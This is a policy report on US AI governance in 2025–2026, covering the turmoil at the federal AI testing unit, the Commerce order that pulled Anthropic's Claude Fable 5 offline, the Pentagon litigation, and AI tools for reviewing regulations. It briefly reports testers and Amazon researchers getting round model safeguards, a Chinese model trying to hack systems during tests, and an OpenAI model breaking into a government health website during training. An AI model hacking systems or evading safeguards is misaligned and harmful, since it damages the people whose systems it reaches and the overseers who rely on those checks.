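### Three names and two lost directors

The Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement standards. The unit survived the move from President Biden to President Trump, but with a new name and mission, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.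 FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* still judged the unit's main role to be largely the same. Its staff would continue to test models, sign voluntary agreements with companies and help them write voluntary standards.

Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a bigger change. The old mission included working with universities and civil society groups. Under the new one, the unit became the industry's main contact in government and was meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Oduro concedes that outside groups had already struggled under Biden to get bias and discrimination taken seriously. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's work four months before Lutnick's announcement, so the Trump administration was not alone in narrowing the focus.

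In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the unit's director. The White House asked him to resign after four days. It had only just realised where he used to work, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned three months later, in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), writing to Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both directors. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became the unit's acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

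The unit also stopped publishing most of its work. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gave the job of developing classified tests to the Treasury and two security agencies. About a week later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the unit to halt its public assessments while they carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Staff kept testing models for the government. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work the unit already did.

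A Republican and a Democrat in Congress objected. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026), the Republican, argued that published findings help outside researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna pointed out that under the administration's own AI plan, the unit was supposed to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and that its latest work no longer included such findings.

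The halt had at least one exception. In July the unit and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to hack systems during the tests. The White House may have allowed this exception because the model was Chinese or because Britain was a partner. Neither reason would apply to an ordinary assessment of an American model.

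By October the unit had become CAISSI, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Singapore's CNA relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, described the new arrangement as informal.

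### What voluntary access lets testers see

At Bletchley Park in 2023, the leading companies agreed that governments could test their next models before release, but they did not commit to dates or a particular kind of access. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to early access. The American unit signed written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. By the end of 2024, about a year after Bletchley, it and AISI had published their first results on named models, in joint assessments of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release.

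Early access lets testers compare rival companies' models on the same tasks and try to defeat their safeguards before the public can. In December 2025 AISI published findings from more than 30 models. The best completed beginner-level hacking tasks about half the time, compared with about a tenth early in 2024, and one completed tasks that normally require a person with ten years' experience. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was becoming harder. Defeating one model's protection against biological misuse took about ten minutes, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours.

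Testers cannot compel companies to cooperate. A company can offer a few days of access instead of a few weeks, or withhold the version without safeguards, which would show most clearly what the model can do. If testers find a serious flaw, the company decides whether to fix it before release. But companies have reasons to cooperate, since a government can offer knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that most private testers lack. Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, praised the American unit's testing, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the unit's role.

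In at least one case, the American government itself hid an arrangement that companies had accepted. In May 2026 the unit announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The Hindustan Times story reports that White House officials told the unit to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order.

Testers do not need permission to examine open-weight models, because anyone can download them. This partly explains why so many of the American unit's published assessments concern Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). But once testers can download a model, everyone else can too, and nobody can recall it.

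Tests before release can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens earlier. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government health website did so during training. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

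The American AI Security Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in November 2026, would make access compulsory. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 30 days to review the most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an understaffed reviewer could not delay it indefinitely, but understaffing could also let a dangerous model through. The bill gives the work to the NSA instead of CAISSI.

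### What explains the gap

Money explains much of the difference in what the two bodies can do. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the unit would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to establish it in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But with far less money, and under governments of both parties, its staff produced work that companies and senators valued. A bigger budget would not have stopped the White House from removing a director or halting reports.

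Hiring rules matter less than they appear to. Federal pay scales make it harder for CAISI to compete for researchers, and it has nothing like AISI's allowance. But when CAISI did attract a director with experience at a leading AI company, the White House removed him because of that experience. At AISI, experience at OpenAI and DeepMind helped people get senior jobs.

Legal status does not explain the gap either, because neither body began with a statute. AISI has kept its funding and its public work under two governing parties since 2023 without a statute, but it has had political protection. Sunak made the institute a personal project, and Labour ministers saw it as a British strength worth paying for. The American unit had no such patron in the White House. Officials who wanted the security agencies to lead on testing saw it as a rival, and its connection with Anthropic became a liability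 after the administration fell out with the company. Its supporters were mostly in Congress and industry.

### The bill to put CAISSI into law

Those supporters chose legislation. On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the halt became public, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0. The bill would establish the unit in law, inside NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director would have no regulatory or enforcement power. The table compares the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) with the unit's problems in 2026.

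| Problem in 2026 | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | Require a director within three months, but give no protection from dismissal |
| Officials halted public reports | Let the director decide whether to publish each assessment |
| A White House security memo on AI threats left the unit out | Include the director in White House discussions of AI policy, with the right to advise the National Security Council directly |
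| Congress allocated only $10 million | Authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide |
| The unit struggled to compete on pay | Allow up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice-president's |

A director who can lose the job in four days may not feel free to publish against the White House's wishes, so the right to decide is weaker than it looks. The bill would also end the unit's legal basis after five years. That would make Congress reconsider a body whose subject changes quickly, but the unit's opponents could also wait for its legal basis to expire.

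Another provision would exempt anything a company shares from public-records requests and bar the unit from publishing it without the company's consent. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more on those terms. Read literally, though, the provision would prevent regulators from acting on a company's data even if testers learned from it that a model was dangerous.

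Obernolte also proposed raising the budget to $100 million and removing the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million insufficient but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but feared that a higher figure might endanger the bill. The committee supported the bill unanimously, but the level of funding remained unsettled.

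If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members arrive in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many of them have promised to investigate how the administration handles AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will be able to issue subpoenas, which matters because letters have achieved little. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that in nearly two years the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests, which covered a range of subjects (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

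### Does closeness to the White House help?

Supporters of moving CAISSI's leaders closer to the president expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The unit has also been left out of decisions, which supports their argument. The June memo on AI threats did not mention it, and in July the White House did not include it in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses. The British example also supports the move, since Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister.

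Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, and so neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Toh wanted officials to explain such decisions in public. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change while the reports stay private.

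Events since Lutnick invited the White House to help manage the unit mostly support the critics. The Associated Press reported in November that the unit still had the same budget and no permanent director. Its leaders will report to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly told it to stop publishing. Bersch and Fukuyama's survey of Brazilian officials also supports independence from politicians. But a testing unit can be close to the head of government and still publish if that leader wants it to, as Britain's did under Sunak, who probably wanted findings he could show to other governments.

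The unit's most visible influence in 2026 came through the Commerce Department, which used export controls in June to block two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fall, still the unit's director, led talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Although Fall could not make a company submit to a test, the department could keep its product off the market.

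## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market in a few hours, without holding a hearing or publishing a notice. Anthropic had released the model to the public three days earlier. At the same time, it had released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that wanted it for defending computer systems. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

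| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models go offline that evening |
| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
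| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 1 August | Deadline for the review framework, which the White House finishes but does not publish |

### A voluntary review that ruled out licences

Ten days before the letter, Trump had offered companies a voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". It could then give officials access for up to 30 days before other partners got the model, and help them choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had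 until 1 August to work out the details. This part of the order could not be used to require a licence or approval for releasing a model.

That clause was narrower than it looked, because it limited only one section of the order and another clause preserved the powers that agencies already had under other laws. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way without a statute, and that the order invoked none. Commerce, however, could cite the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. So the letter did not breach the president's order, but a company that had read the order would hardly have expected such a letter.

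### How one private letter could do it

Export controls normally work through public lists of products and destinations that need a licence. If BIS, the department's export-control bureau, thinks a particular export is dangerous, it can instead send the exporter an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

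BIS does not have to announce these letters in advance, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from notice and comment. Each letter also binds only the company that receives it, so there is no general rule to publish. Acting without notice makes sense for a shipment of chips, since a public proposal would give the buyer months to stock up. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, private letters are often followed by broader public restrictions. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Fable letter had no interagency review.

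The letter also restricted access for people inside the United States, through the rules on deemed exports. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access too, perhaps including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that his administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from these rules because of the effect on American business.

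Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power in the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for an order that also stopped Canadians from using the model.

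Both grounds depend on whether using a model counts as an export. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained, because BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. The rules also let companies share compiled software with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct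 the original code from it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls the legal framework "facially plausible", because an answer that helps somebody build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. That theory would support a ban on certain answers, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to stop.

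### What the government knew

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and what happened next.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the weakness. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

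Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the weakness narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible, so recalling a model over a narrow weakness would halt every new release in the industry. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several less capable models, one of them Chinese, had matched the results in Amazon's report.

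More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. McGuire agreed with the administration that models this powerful need regulation, but found its approach reactive and chaotic.

Neither Anthropic nor Amazon is a neutral source. Anthropic was losing customers every day the order lasted. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem, although it also develops its own AI models. Anthropic's main claim is easier to test than the government's, because outsiders can run the other models and compare, while the government has never published its evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, and that the government makes its own assessments. When members asked whether BIS had done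 its own analysis of the model, he pointed to the Commerce unit that tests AI models, then called CAISI.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different impression of that unit's findings. It says the unit's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials consider too dangerous. But it is hard to find public evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, which would justify recalling this model and no other. Based on what is known, the evidence was too weak for an order of this size.

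The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result of the change, Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic might have made the same change without losing 18 days of business, since Sacks says officials asked for it before issuing the order.

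### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Many people doubted the government's motives because the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already in court with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term the government usually reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He announced the label on 27 February 2026, the day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day.

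The dispute was about a contract that the Pentagon wanted to cover "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop these two. If it refused, he would apply the label, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline.

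Hegseth made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. It won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The court also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand and had shown no urgency that would excuse this. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, because days earlier Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

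Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might tamper with a system, while the statute in the California case covers only an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the military does with it, even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the statute requires before a designation, but called the error harmless. It also attributed the designation to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public statements. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC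 v. United States Department of War* listed as open in mid-November.

Two courts therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same events about why the government acted. That makes it unwise to treat the Fable order as plain revenge, or to rule revenge out. Hegseth weakened the government's case by celebrating the Fable letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

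The litigation also gives an idea of how fast a court can act. The California court suspended the first designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued over Fable 5 on the evening of the letter and a court had moved equally quickly, the suspension would have come on 29 June, the day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. The Washington court refused to suspend the second designation because it was reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of AI technology during a war. Given these dates, it is easy to see why Anthropic chose to negotiate over Fable 5.

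### Did other companies face the same treatment?

Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. If that ability was itself the danger, Commerce should have acted against those models too. Commerce's export policy was also hard to reconcile with the letter. In 2025 BIS had announced it was rescinding the Biden administration's limits on exporting model weights, and McGuire complained that loopholes still let the chips used to build such models go to China.

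OpenAI's experience complicates the charge that the government was singling out Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having told the government about their participation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch 12 days later. The administration was evidently worried about powerful models in general, although it made a request to OpenAI before launch and issued an order to Anthropic after launch.

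OpenAI's consent was probably not free, since it came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best product in an evening. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, had reached nearly the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's launch. Kessler's remarks in July supported their argument. Asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

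The terms of partial relief were more consistent with a security concern. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the letter of 26 June, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and left Fable 5 blocked. That choice makes sense given who could use each model, since officials knew every organisation on the Mythos list, while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

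### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Mainly large companies had read it, and developers of open-source models had largely been left out.

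CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that month that the White House had still not released the framework. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 13 October. He wrote that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which relies on such access.

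The administration has since added an AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee at each company to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House published those dates on 3 December, and CNA's account of its statement does not mention releasing the framework.

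Officials have good reason to keep the tests classified, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, and a company that has not read the framework cannot usefully volunteer for it. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers would at least know whether officials will review them.

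### Regulation by discretion

Some months before the Fable order, the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that the Trump administration regulates AI heavily, despite being seen as deregulating it. She pointed to trade restrictions, immigration controls, shares in private companies and similar tools that officials can use as they choose, without public deliberation. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman make a similar argument and call it "presidential regulation". The Fable letter is a good example, because it controlled a private product as tightly as any regulation could, yet the government did not have to propose it, take comments on it or explain it in public. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly complains that the White House shapes the industry case by case without spelling out any rules.

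The political scientist Henry Farrell takes Nelson's argument further in *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, published in Programmable Mutter. He points out that national security law has always given presidents this kind of freedom, and that Biden used it too when his administration tried to control who could buy AI chips around the world. Farrell compares export controls with financial sanctions. American officials have kept the sanctions rules vague, and banks avoid transactions that are probably legal because they fear punishment. An AI company that does not know what will prompt a letter may likewise agree to far more than the law requires.

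Farrell also thinks Anthropic is caught in its own position, since it has supported strong national-security powers over AI and is now subject to them. This is a little unfair. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the government to be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Commerce used a power roughly like the one he described, but without the outside assessment or the protection.

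Bagley's case against procedure does not cover this order, because he relied on Congress, the president and agencies' own rules to keep officials in line. Here Congress had written a broad law years before models like Fable 5 existed, and the officials acting were the president's appointees. The letter lacked even the plain statement of reasons that the 1946 act requires for an ordinary rule.

### Could anything slower have worked?

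The lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). If officials believed that foreign users could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, Loveless argues, the cautious step was to stop the export first and settle the technical argument later. Every other route was too slow, since an ordinary rule takes months at best and the voluntary review would not exist until August. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done something similar.

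Judged only on speed, the order did well. The letter came three days after Fable 5's public release, and the time to comply was about 90 minutes, according to reports collected by the law firm Spencer Fane. No other US action on AI has been nearly as fast.

But the need for speed does not excuse the letter's other faults, since most of them saved no time. By the White House's own account, officials spent hours that day pleading with Anthropic. Someone could have used one of those hours to write down the danger and what Anthropic had to do to end it. The need for speed does not explain the 18 days either, because after the first night the models were offline and officials had time to publish their reasons, consult other departments and show Anthropic the evidence.

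How urgent the order was also depends on the disputed evidence. Carril's model of purchasing, adjusted to account for delay, favours discretion in large decisions only when waiting would destroy enough of the benefit. If Fable 5 gave attackers something new, waiting a week could have done serious harm, and the letter was a reasonable gamble. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model, taking Fable 5 offline protected almost nobody, and waiting a week to check would have done little harm. An emergency power is still worth having, because officials will sometimes be right about the danger. They would have had a stronger case for using it in June if they had tested the rival models first.

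### Undoing the order

As with the AI diffusion rule, the lack of procedure made the controls quick both to impose and to remove. Lutnick needed only another letter to lift them. The models came back with almost the same abilities, but in the meantime customers had lost access to tools they had paid for. If officials act on weak evidence, it is much better for them to do so in a way they can undo.

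The order has still had lasting effects. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations in the United States. Anthropic has separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers and a share of its computing power. Some of this continues older cooperation, and much of it may be sensible, but the two sides settled it in private, so other companies cannot find out what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. As the title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) suggests, Commerce could send another letter at any time.

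The order also worked only because Anthropic kept the model on computers it controlled and cut off access within hours. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls do not suit software because they need a physical chokepoint, such as a crate with a serial number. That is right about sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do, but servers that a company controls are also a chokepoint. An is-informed letter is therefore strongest against companies that keep their models closed and obey the law. It cannot restrict a model like Kimi K3 once people have downloaded it.

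## Using AI to draft and prune government rules

The Fable order was fast because the Commerce Department left out nearly every step that normally comes before a government restriction. AI could in principle do much of the reading and writing those steps involve, so officials could keep them and still save time. It could also help officials find old rules that no longer serve a purpose. If both worked, governments could regain some of their speed without giving up safeguards.

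Pahlka illustrates the scale of the job with New Jersey, where 7,119 pages of active rules govern unemployment insurance. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she called a programme like that impossible to administer. It is most fragile in a crisis, when claims can rise ten or twentyfold. The host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that untangling the rules by hand would take tens of thousands of hours, and that AI could do 95 per cent of the work. Pahlka agreed that the tools make the job a lot easier, but said that although AI can rewrite the law, it cannot get that law passed.

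### Finding out what the law says

Governments often do not know what their own rules contain. In the 1980s the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes and gave up after two years. Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) has built a system for searching legal codes, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software splits a code into separate provisions and attaches the definitions, headings and cross-references needed to understand each one. A language model then compares every provision with a description of what the researchers are looking for. *What Is the Law?*, by the same team, reports that a STARA search for federal crimes found 1,983 provisions, seven times as many as the best general-purpose AI research tool the team tried.

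Unemployment insurance has provided a harder test. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) turned the results into 1,647 yes-or-no questions. STARA answered 83 per cent correctly, compared with 64 per cent for a commercial tool from LexisNexis and 58 per cent for one from Westlaw. Always answering yes would have scored 50 per cent. Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were omissions by the government's lawyers, who had missed programmes in five states that help unemployed people start businesses. Correcting for such omissions raised STARA's score to 92 per cent.

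The corrected score probably overstates STARA's accuracy slightly. The researchers, some of whom helped to build it, mainly rechecked the answers that had been marked wrong against the official survey, so they could have missed questions where STARA and the lawyers made the same mistake. Even at 92 per cent, about 130 of the answers would be wrong. That accuracy is good enough for a list that a lawyer will check, but not for deciding whether somebody gets a benefit.

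### San Francisco's 13 months

San Francisco's laws, together with the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, run to about 16 million words. The City Attorney's Office asked RegLab to find every duty to produce a regular report, and STARA's search found 528, including one to report on newspaper racks every two years. The number of these duties had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10 per cent.

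City lawyers then checked each result by hand and asked the departments which reports they still needed. The city could change 488 of the duties by ordinance. In June 2025 the City Attorney, David Chiu, proposed scrapping 140 of them and lightening another 34. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that a related search for the city's boards and committees took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents, compared with an estimated $3,000 by hand. But checking the reporting duties, consulting departments and writing the proposal took about as long as they would have without AI.

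The proposal then waited about a year, and by the time the supervisors were ready to vote, it ran to more than 360 pages. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, objected that nobody could review and summarise it in two days, according to San Francisco Public Press. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, used Anthropic's Claude to work out what would change. Mission Local (2026) reports that the board postponed the vote by two weeks, and that amendments made in that time restored several reports, including some on domestic violence and sexual harassment. The ordinance passed seven to four, and the board adopted it on 21 July 2026, 13 months after Chiu proposed it.

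The postponement was worthwhile because it saved reports that the board turned out to want. Opponents also objected to a change that survived, which cut the city's audits of its surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Software that searches for reporting duties can flag both a report on newspaper racks and an audit of police cameras without recognizing that the audit is a check on power. AI made it easy to put many changes into one ordinance, but the supervisors and the public could read no faster than before. Calvillo proposed sending very long bills back to be split into "bite-sized ordinances", which would add a step, though probably a useful one.

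### A federal tool that started from deletion

In the summer of 2025 DOGE offered the federal housing department, HUD, a more ambitious tool called SweetREX, after a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the instructions and slides, which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through a records request.

The software produced a spreadsheet that listed each section of HUD's regulations, with a finding on whether a statute required it and a recommendation to keep or delete it. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) instructed staff to treat deletion as "the default case". Officials had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that no statute required, but only one to justify deleting a section against the software's advice. Some criteria were legal, such as whether a rule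 had a clear basis in statute, and others were policy judgments, such as whether its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits. Bagley complains that American procedure favours inaction. SweetREX's procedure would have been no more neutral, because it favoured repeal.

According to the slides, lawyers' work on each section would fall from 30 hours to 1.2 hours. Within that, the time for analysing more than 100,000 public comments would fall from ten hours to 12 minutes. At that speed the software would process about 140 comments a second, and the lawyers would see only its summary. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the ten-hour baseline was unrealistic, because reviewing comments often took weeks even when a rule was urgent.

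DOGE hoped to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that HUD used DOGE's AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. DOGE expected to send the White House a wave of repeals in autumn 2025, but it did not arrive, according to Notice & Comment. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop it was unclear whether HUD had repealed anything on the tool's advice. The tool did not shorten the comment periods and White House reviews that a repeal normally involves. The White House had also been noncommittal about the plan, so lack of political support may have mattered as much as these procedures.

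### A draft rule in 20 minutes

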